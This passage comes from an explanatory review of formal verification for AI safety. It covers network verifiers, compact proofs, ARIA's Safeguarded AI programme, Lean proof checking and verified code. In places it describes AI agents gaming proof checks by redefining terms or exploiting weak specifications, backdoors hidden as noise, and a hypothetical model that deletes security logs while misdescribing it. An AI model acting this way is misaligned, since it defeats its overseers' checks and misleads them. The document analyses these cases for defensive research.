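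With language models, it is also unclear which set of inputs to verify. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that treats the model as a black box may have to try every possible string. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{47}$ strings of only ten tokens. The verifier therefore needs a set with a compact description, and nobody has such a description for "every request a user might make".

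In the competition's benchmark closest to chatbot safety, the verifier checks a small classifier with about 4,000 parameters, rather than the language model that produces its inputs. In one of the benchmark's two datasets, the classifier has to recognise when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of each question, and a language model turned each paraphrase into a list of 30 numbers. The verifier then checks that the classifier gives the right answer everywhere in the box that contains those lists. The proof does not cover any new paraphrase that falls outside the box.

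*Vertex-Softmax* (2026) notes that existing guarantees for large language models do not cover the worst case of the transformer itself. One method, for example, erases parts of a prompt and runs a safety filter on what is left. It guarantees that an attacker can't hide a harmful prompt from the filter by adding a limited number of tokens. This guarantee is useful, but it only covers prompts that the filter would have caught without the added tokens.

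### Compact proofs

Understanding how a network works can make a proof about it much shorter. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 151 small transformers. Each had a single attention head and had learned to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. There are about 16.8 million possible inputs, few enough to run a network on all of them. Doing so proves the network's exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how it works, but the proof is very long.

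They then studied how the networks solved the task. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as it gives the next lower integer, so the largest usually dominates, and the head copies whatever it attends to. Because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of smaller numbers can't distort the output more than the worst of them would alone. The verifier therefore needs to check only inputs with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last, and one other. A further shortcut groups all sufficiently small numbers together and uses the worst case for the group.

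| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Group the small numbers, with refined error bounds | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Group the small numbers, with cruder error bounds | $2^{21}$ | 34.9% |

The second proof needs about four million times fewer operations than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points weaker. Shorter proofs generally gave weaker guarantees because the researchers had to assume the worst about everything the proofs left out. But a better understanding of the network could strengthen a guarantee without lengthening the proof. The last two rows differ because the refined bounds use the fact that some parts of the network hardly vary with certain inputs. Among proofs that simplified the attention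 scores to a single pattern, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the pattern more closely.

Compact proofs give interpretability researchers a way to grade an explanation. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a stronger guarantee indicates a more accurate explanation, and a shorter proof indicates a simpler one. The comparison with brute force is also fair, so compact proofs pass the first two questions of the test on this task.

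Small, patternless errors are the main obstacle to proving properties of larger networks. Gross and colleagues approximated each of several matrices closely, but had to assume that the errors would combine in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the real error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suggest that heuristic arguments about typical errors might replace the worst-case assumption. Gross warns on the page *Provably safe AI*, from the mentoring programme MATS, that if researchers cannot compress the noise, "maybe there's an adversary hiding". A deliberately planted backdoor could look like noise to someone who doesn't know the trigger.

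Later work has extended the approach only a little. In 2024 Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and colleagues applied it to networks that had learned to combine elements of a mathematical group. Their proof was about three times faster than brute force and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from an interpretability finding about a single input and tries to prove that it also holds for similar inputs. In a tiny language model, the certificates distinguished two attention heads when they covered a set of inputs shaped by real paraphrases, but not when they covered a simple ball of nearby inputs. The choice of input set therefore matters even when the aim is only to understand a model.

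### Adding a model of the world

A developer usually cares about what happens after a network produces its output. In 2024 David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a general design for proving things about these consequences, which they called guaranteed safe AI. Their co-authors included Yoshua Bengio and Nora Ammann. The design has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
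- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model.

The guarantee may be probabilistic. If the modellers are unsure how the world works, they can include every version $W$ that they consider possible and require

$$\max_W \Pr\nolimits_W(\text{harm}\mid\text{system}) \le \delta$$

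for some small $\delta$.

A simplified power grid shows how the parts fit together. Britain's grid runs at 50 hertz, and the frequency drops when demand exceeds supply. Let $x$ be the deviation from 50 hertz. Once a second, a neural network reads $x$ and orders batteries to charge or discharge, which changes the frequency by $u(x)$. Demand and weather change it by a further amount $d$. The world model is

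$$x_{\text{next}} = x + u(x) + d, \qquad |d| \le 0.1$$

and the specification says that $x$ must always stay between −0.5 and 0.5.

The verifier uses bound propagation to prove that the network keeps $x+u(x)$ between −0.4 and 0.4 whenever $x$ is between −0.5 and 0.5. Adding a disturbance of at most 0.1 keeps the next value between −0.5 and 0.5. A frequency that starts in the safe range therefore stays there forever, although the verifier checked only one step.

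The safe range is a certificate here, meaning that it is easy to check once someone has found it. On a real grid it would depend on thousands of variables, and nobody could write it by hand. In *Safeguarded AI*, her 2026 plan for a British research programme, Ammann therefore suggests training a second neural network to act as the certificate. The search for a certificate can be as complicated as necessary, because people only have to trust the program that checks the result.

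Researchers have tried parts of this at a modest scale. Kaulen and colleagues describe a competition benchmark for networks with up to 680,000 parameters that predict how to run a power system. The verifier checks that power balances at every junction and that lines, generators and voltages stay within or close to their limits. It checks each prediction separately and doesn't follow the grid over time. Another benchmark involves verifying learned safety certificates for control systems, but those systems have only two to six variables. Sasaki et al. (2026) report on a companion competition for networks in closed control loops, where each action affects the next input. Loose bounds are a bigger problem in a loop because the error from one step enters the next.

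### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The British agency ARIA has backed the proposal with a £59 million programme. Dalrymple published the original plan in early 2024, and the work is due to end in late 2027. The plan had three parts: a common language and software for world models, specifications and proofs; machine learning to help build the models and train verifiable systems; and real applications. ARIA wanted to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. It hoped for quantitative guarantees like those people expect for nuclear power and passenger aviation.

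ARIA had reserved £18 million for a non-profit that would do the machine learning from early 2026, but in late 2025 it abandoned that plan and moved the money to the software tools. It also cancelled the main funding call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity instead. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's public page, explains that general AI models had improved faster than expected, so building specialised systems to use the tools seemed less worthwhile than improving the tools. This rapid progress also disproved an assumption behind the applications, that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available.

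Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds a political reason for the change. The original programme was meant to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers. She considers timely international agreement less likely now, so the programme aims to make society more resilient instead. Proofs were originally meant mainly to limit what a powerful AI system could do, but under the new plan AI agents mainly produce proofs about other things, starting with software. These proofs could reduce the damage a misaligned system does, for example by leaving it fewer security flaws to exploit, but they don't make the system itself safer.

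The tools now have four strands:

- theory that would let very different kinds of model share one mathematical language
- databases in which many AI agents can store and check proofs in parallel
- ways for people to write and audit specifications
- research on who should decide what the specifications require.

Ammann compares the theoretical ambition to the relational model of 1970, on which most business databases still rest.

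The programme's published results are still modest. ARIA highlights a team led by the start-up HASH. The team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains, built mathematical models of their processes, and identified promising uses for the technology. It is now working with companies on products. Such models are a necessary first step, but neither HASH nor ARIA has yet presented a deployed controller with a proved safety guarantee. The programme has a year left, and its directors expect the most important applications to come after it ends.

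### The seed projects

ARIA's 15 smaller projects, outside the main programme, cover a wider range of mathematics. Judging by their titles and teams, they fall into roughly four kinds.

| Kind | Number | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Verifying software and hardware | 4 | Constraint programming; hardware-level AI safety; the benchmarks SFBench and FV-Spec |
| Theory of learning and agents | 6 | Singular learning theory; Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda; Dovetail Research; eliciting latent knowledge; human inductive bias; physical and intentional stances |
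| Building explicit models of the world | 4 | Logic-based expert systems; extracting scientific knowledge from text; generating probabilistic programs; calculating risks |
| Constraining how agents plan | 1 | SafePlanBench and logically constrained reinforcement learning |

Several of the researchers also appear elsewhere in the field. Murfet's project is on singular learning theory, and Skalse, who criticised that theory, has the project on expert systems. Gross leads SFBench, and Manino works on hardware. The projects that build explicit models are probably the most relevant to guaranteed safe AI, which depends on world models that nobody has yet written. The project on eliciting latent knowledge is closer to interpretability and addresses how to get a model to report what it knows.

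### Can anyone write the world model?

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal verification is unlikely to give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near future. A proof works on symbols, so it applies to the world only as far as the symbols describe it. Physics, chemistry and biology have no complete set of rules from which to prove what will happen. Even with such rules, a verifier would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic has also argued that formal verification is overrated as a route to AI safety.

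In the grid example, this could go wrong if a large power station suddenly disconnected and lowered the frequency by 0.3 hertz in one second. If $x+u(x)$ was −0.4, the deviation would become −0.7, well outside the safe range. The proof would still be correct, but its assumption about $d$ would be false. The engineers could allow for disturbances of 0.3 from the start, but the controller would then have to keep $x+u(x)$ between −0.2 and 0.2, which would require more or faster batteries. Even the designers of the power-system benchmark acknowledge that the changes in demand they test don't exactly match physical laws.

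Safety is much harder to prove for a general AI assistant. To prove that its answers will never help someone make a dangerous pathogen, researchers would need a model of biology and of what people do with information. They would be unsure which variables to use to describe people, whereas for a power station they are unsure only about the values of a few numbers.

Defenders of the proposal reply that engineers already rely on imperfect models when they certify aircraft and nuclear plants, and that a model can be good enough for a narrow purpose without being complete. This seems right for a grid controller or a supply chain. The argument is less reassuring for general agents, the systems that worry alignment researchers most, because people want to use them in situations nobody has modelled.

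A world model can also include its own uncertainty. Ammann wants the common language to express both probabilities and cases where nobody can assign one. The proof then covers every possibility the modellers have allowed for. Allowing for more possibilities makes the guarantee more believable but harder to achieve, and the proof still can't cover those nobody thought of.

To handle surprises, Ammann proposes a monitor that compares observations with the world model while the system runs. If they don't match, a simpler backup controller can take over. This works well when the world departs from the model slowly. In the grid example, however, the monitor detects the loss of the power station only after the frequency has left the safe range, so the backup can limit the damage but can't prevent the violation.

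AI systems may eventually write much better world models than people can, but Dickson doubted they would help soon enough to matter. AI has since become far better at formal mathematics, which weakens his argument about the effort proofs require but has less effect on his argument about physical data. Using AI to write the assumptions of a safety proof is also somewhat circular, since a misaligned system could write subtly bad ones. Ammann says the programme's approach doesn't require blind trust in AI agents, but acknowledges that their usefulness depends on how aligned and reliable they are. One of the programme's open questions is whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

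Cybersecurity avoids much of the difficulty of modelling the world, because a program's code largely determines what it does. Proofs about AI-written software therefore need a much smaller world model than proofs about a power grid. ARIA did not cite this difficulty as a reason for its change of plan.

### What the specification has to carry

Formal verification has made progress on bounding rare failures, at least for small networks. A verifier can determine in minutes whether a classifier gives an image the same label under every permitted change. Testing cannot establish this because there are too many changes to try. A competition between verification tools also compares them with simple attacks and simple bounds, which makes progress easy to measure.

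People still have to specify what they want. Ammann writes that as AI systems do more of the proving, people will have to place more of their trust in the specifications and the assumptions around them. For an image classifier, researchers have translated "don't make dangerous mistakes" into "don't change the label when no pixel changes by more than 1/255", which doesn't cover fog or a sticker on a road sign. The grid's frequency limits are much closer to what its operators care about, which makes grid control a more promising application.

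Harm is difficult to define even with a good world model. Ammann mentions one specification that would limit the probability of a harmful outcome compared with the system doing nothing, so that a controller isn't blamed for a storm. But if doing nothing would lead to a blackout, a controller that lets the blackout happen would also meet the specification, because it adds no harm. The specification would also need to include a standard for the controller's performance, and someone would have to decide what level of risk is acceptable. ARIA has funded six teams from economics, law, philosophy and other fields to study how specifications could reflect society's values.

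A proof likewise turns the problem of predicting generalisation into an assumption about inputs. It establishes how a network behaves on every input in a chosen set, including inputs unlike its training data, but the developer still has to judge whether the situations that arise in use will belong to that set. Sensors can check this every second for a grid controller. For a language model, researchers would first need to describe the set, then build a verifier for networks over ten million times larger than the transformers in the competition.

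## Machine-checked proofs of AI-written code and alignment theory

ARIA now favours AI-written proofs about software, which have become very cheap to produce over the past year. Resolution hopes AI agents can apply the same proof-writing skill to alignment theory. In both cases a computer can check every step of a proof, but people still have to decide whether the proven statement means what they intend.

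### What a proof checker checks

Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write definitions, statements and proofs. A part of it called the kernel checks each proof step by step. Suppose we define a number as even if it equals $2n$ for some whole number $n$. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, we write the numbers as $2j$ and $2k$, give $j+k$ as the whole number that the definition requires, and cite the rule that $2j+2k=2(j+k)$. The kernel confirms that the rule holds, that it applies here and that the result fits the definition, and it would reject the proof if we gave $j-k$ instead.

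The check is the same whether the prover found $j+k$ by insight, by trial and error or by copying it, so a user doesn't have to trust the prover. The kernel will reject a false step even if a deceptive AI system submits it.

The user has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the statement. A second, independently written kernel can repeat the check. Lean has three standard axioms, and a careful user rejects any others, since an agent that could add an axiom could assume the theorem. The user also has to reject any proof that contains the placeholder "sorry", which lets a writer leave a proof for later.

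An agent can change a theorem's meaning without changing its wording by redefining a term it uses. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of IsGreatest, which normally means that a number belongs to a set and that nothing in the set is larger. An agent that redefines it to mean only "belongs to the set" can prove a theorem that appears to say 3 is the greatest element of {3, 7, 9}.

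A program called Comparator guards against this. It builds the original file and the agent's version separately, confirms that the statement and every definition behind it are the same, rejects placeholders and extra axioms, and runs the proof through the kernel again. *EUREKA* (Ganguly, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a public proving service that uses Comparator.

Such precautions can lower scores considerably. Lwin gave coding agents 100 proof tasks from existing software-verification projects. Claude Code and Codex, working without Lwin's framework, solved 93 to 100 of them under the benchmark's own rules but only 82 to 89 when Lwin disallowed non-standard axioms. Some proofs had inherited gaps from the projects they built on.

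### How cheap proof has become

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$ when $n$ is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles presented a proof in 1993. Two months later a reviewer found a serious gap, which took Wiles about a year to repair. In 2024 Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a community project to translate the proof into Lean. Its members expected the translation to take years.

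Dozens of Claude agents completed a Lean formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days in August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that they wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems, with occasional high-level instructions from one researcher. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a comparator tool confirmed that the theorem's statement matches the one in Lean's main mathematical library.

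*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) reports a later, even faster run, in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without a researcher directing them. They used a third as many output tokens, and their proof was a seventh as long. But they started with a list of 59 milestones, the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas from the first run, which presumably saved them a lot of work.

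The company Axiom Math then took on the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Roughly 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of Lean. Most of the errors they found in the published work were minor, but 34 departures from it were noteworthy. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues explain that they found a problem in a published argument for the theorem and used a different one.

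Nobody is going to read all 43 million lines, but to know what the agents proved, people only have to read the final statement and the definitions it depends on. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that takes a few minutes. For the classification of finite simple groups, it takes much longer, because the statement refers to 18 infinite families of groups and 26 exceptional groups, and an error in one definition would change the theorem.

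Smaller proofs now cost very little. Ganguly and colleagues' service, which runs the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, proved 670 of 672 problems from a university mathematics competition. At list prices, this comes to 17 cents a problem, including failed attempts.

In The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, Buzzard says we learn nothing about mathematics from the Fermat result but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. He expects the same techniques to check mathematics written by language models, which now takes people a great deal of work. This would help people supervise stronger systems. For example, when five mathematicians disagreed about an AI system's answer to an Erdős problem, Lean would have required the system to name the theorem behind the disputed step and show that it applied.

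### Programs that come with proofs

In verified code generation, a model receives a specification and writes both a program and a proof that the program meets it. The proof covers every possible input, not only those that someone tried in software tests.

In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) assembled the first large test, with 12,504 specifications in three languages. They tried nine models on most of the usable specifications. In Dafny, 82% of the tasks were solved by at least one model, compared with 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus fill in many steps of a proof automatically, whereas Lean leaves more of them to the person or model writing the proof.

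About a year later, Ganguly and colleagues' service solved all 77 tasks in the AlgoVeri set, writing each program and its proof in Lean for an average of 9 cents. For another set, VERINA, Ganguly and colleagues supplied the programs, and the service completed the proofs for 188 of the 189 tasks. In the 2025 test, the nine models together had solved 25% of the VERINA tasks in Lean, but they had to write the programs as well.

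Larger programs are harder because their parts depend on each other. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) adapted 43 software projects with 2,705 specifications in total and gave agents 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, met 87% of the specifications but completed only 27 projects. Ye and colleagues count only completed projects as successes, since an unproved specification may hide a bug. There were ten projects that no agent completed. The agents usually failed to find properties that hold across a whole project or to build a shared set of lemmas about them. Stronger models have come out since, and the Fermat agents managed a far larger structure of lemmas, so these results probably understate what agents can do now.

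### A sorting program that loses data

Suppose a company wants a program to sort a list of payments. Its engineers write a specification that says the output $b$ must be in order:

$$b_i \le b_j \quad\text{whenever } i<j$$

A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no pair of entries that could be in the wrong order. The proof takes a line or two and Lean accepts it, even though the program deletes every payment it receives.

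The engineers could add requirements one at a time. The table shows what each version still allows when the input is 3, 1, 1, 2.

| Specification | An output it allows |
|---|---|
| In order | the empty list |
| In order, with the same number of entries | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| In order, same number of entries, no values added or missing | 1, 2, 3, 3 |
| In order, with each value appearing as often as in the input | 1, 1, 2, 3 only |

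In the third row, the program has lost a payment of 1 and added a payment of 3 that was never made. Only the last version rules out this error.

Models do exploit such gaps. Bursuc and colleagues show an example in which the checker accepted a program that returned an empty list instead of sorting the list and removing duplicates. When they inspected a sample of successful solutions, they judged about 9% of the specifications too weak and found another 15% badly translated from their sources.

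The last specification in the table still sets no limit on how long the program may take. It allows a program that tries every possible order, and 20 different payments can be ordered in about 2.4 billion billion ways. *P³* (2026) reports that agents sometimes meet a specification with impractical programs of this kind.

A prover is much better at exposing specifications that demand too much than those that demand too little. If a specification is impossible to meet, agents will fail to prove it and may prove that it is impossible. Ganguly and colleagues' service disproved the one VERINA task it could not prove, because the statement lacked a necessary condition. Ye and colleagues invited agents to submit such disproofs and used them to correct several errors in their benchmark. A missing requirement, however, makes the proof easier, so the agent's work gives no sign of a problem. Ye and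 colleagues acknowledge that their method can't ensure that a specification is complete.

Small examples can help expose gaps in a specification. Swamy and Lahiri (2026), in *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests*, had agents take one concrete input and prove the expected output from the specification alone. For a sorting program, an agent might have to prove that 3, 1, 2 becomes 1, 2, 3. This is impossible if the specification requires only that the output be in order, because an empty list would also satisfy it.

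They applied this to 52 textbook algorithms that agents had already written and verified, and found gaps in eight. One specification allowed a data table to refuse every new entry as if it were full. Another allowed wrong answers from an algorithm that should connect all the points in a network using the links with the smallest total weight. The agents then repaired the gaps, with the researchers criticising their attempts. Swamy and Lahiri warn that small tests can miss problems, and that an agent which writes both the tests and the specification might fit one to the other.

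A specification can also be wrong about the world outside the program. Computer Things' *Three ways formally verified code can go wrong in practice* discusses verified programs that pad text to a chosen width. The Lean version adds too few dashes before a Hebrew letter with several marks attached, because what a reader sees as one character can be several in Unicode.

### Can AI agents do alignment theory?

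Resolution wants agents to do their own research as well as check existing results. Agents can already run experiments and prove theorems, so the difficulty is telling real from apparent progress. Experiments filter out some bad ideas, and Resolution argues that proofs provide a second filter. Its founders say that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an incomplete proof is worth hundreds.

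Suppose agents propose 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good. If all the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones pass experiments, 99 bad ideas remain with the 10 good ones. If attempts at proof then eliminate nine-tenths of those bad ideas, about 10 bad ideas remain, so about half of the surviving ideas are good. People could then supervise many more agents, because they would waste less time on ideas that fail.

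The calculation assumes that the filters' errors are unrelated. If a bad idea passed the experiments because the researchers measured honesty wrongly, and the theorem defines honesty the same way, the proof may not eliminate the idea.

Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues develop a broader version of this worry in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Two of them, Geoffrey Irving and Jacob Pfau, later helped found Resolution, so the critique comes partly from people trying to make automation work. The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps judge whether the next is safe to deploy. The agents and their human colleagues have to estimate the probability that the new model is secretly pursuing its own aims. The paper argues that this estimate could be badly wrong even if none of the agents tries to sabotage it.

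Some research tasks are crisp, meaning experts can reliably agree whether an answer is right. Proving a theorem is one of the paper's examples. Others are fuzzy, such as deciding how much an honesty test reveals about a model's behaviour after deployment. People can judge some fuzzy tasks well, but their judgement of others is systematically flawed, and an agent trained on it will learn the same flaws.

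Combining evidence is one of the hard fuzzy tasks. Suppose researchers run ten studies of a model, and a dangerous model has a 50% chance of passing each one. If the studies are independent, it passes all ten about 0.1% of the time. Now suppose all ten rely on the same theory of how models behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a dangerous model would pass every study when the theory is wrong, its chance of passing all ten rises to about 10%, even though the researchers reported each result correctly.

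Agents' errors may also be harder to catch than those of human researchers. Training rewards work that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain tend to be those that reviewers miss. Some will be unlike human mistakes, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. In most sciences later work would correct such errors, but wrongly judging a dangerous model safe could lead a developer to deploy it before anyone noticed the mistake.

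A proof checker doesn't address most of these problems, because it only checks whether proofs are valid. It could even make the definitions less reliable, because if developers reward agents for accepted proofs, agents benefit from definitions that make theorems easy to prove. Ye and colleagues' results give some reason for concern, since the grader rejected about 14% of their strongest agent's unfinished specifications as attempts to cheat.

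The critique also suggests an advantage of theory. It is easier to see how pieces of evidence are related when an assessment combines fewer of them, and one strong theorem might replace dozens of overlapping experiments. The assessment would then depend heavily on the theorem's assumptions, but at least people could list them. Resolution accepts much of the critique. Its founders say choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the judgement of the best human researchers.

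### Definitions of alignment

Suppose an agent proves that a certain training method always produces safe models. The agent defines a model as safe if it never takes an action that its supervisor would reject after reading the model's own description of the action. A model that deletes security logs and describes this as "routine maintenance" could count as safe. Lean would correctly accept the theorem, because the conclusion follows from the definition.

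The objection that the definition ignores misleading descriptions depends on what people mean by "safe", which isn't in the Lean file. Researchers could write a better definition and prove that models that are safe under the first are also safe under the second. But they would still have to judge whether the second definition was right, and Lean can't make that judgement either.

Swamy and Lahiri's method suggests a partial remedy. Researchers could describe several models that everyone would call unsafe, including the one that deletes logs, and require a proof that the definition excludes each of them. This would catch the error above. The remedy is partial because the models would cover only the failures that someone has thought of, whereas we know the right output for any list we want to sort.

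Using Lean to check the first theorem about prover-estimator debate would probably have exposed the theorem's faulty definition of stability, because the proof would have failed. But Lean could not show whether the arguments people need for real safety decisions are stable.

### Where checked proofs help

Secure infrastructure is probably the best near-term use of checked proofs. Engineers can often state exactly what they want, for example that a program never writes outside its allocated memory. A proof then rules out a class of flaws that an attacker, human or AI, might exploit.

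Checking AI-written mathematics, including the mathematics of alignment, is also promising. A small group can now verify a theorem that would have taken specialists months to referee. This makes it safer to rely on agents for long technical arguments, provided people study the theorem statements carefully.

Machine-checked proofs help much less with identifying a model's goals or predicting how it will generalise. A programmer writing code to sort payments knows what the right output is, but nobody has a formal definition of a language model's goals to compare with its weights. A proof about generalisation also needs assumptions about how training works. Even if Lean verified every line of Watanabe's theory, that wouldn't show that gradient descent behaves like the posterior.

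The run with 1,000 agents involved both kinds of problem. According to Martin, each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment connected to the outside only through a gateway, and a classifier examined every command before it ran. Engineers could specify that no data leaves the sandbox except through the gateway, and agents could try to prove it. Engineers couldn't write a similar specification for the classifier, because nobody knows how to define exactly which commands are harmful.
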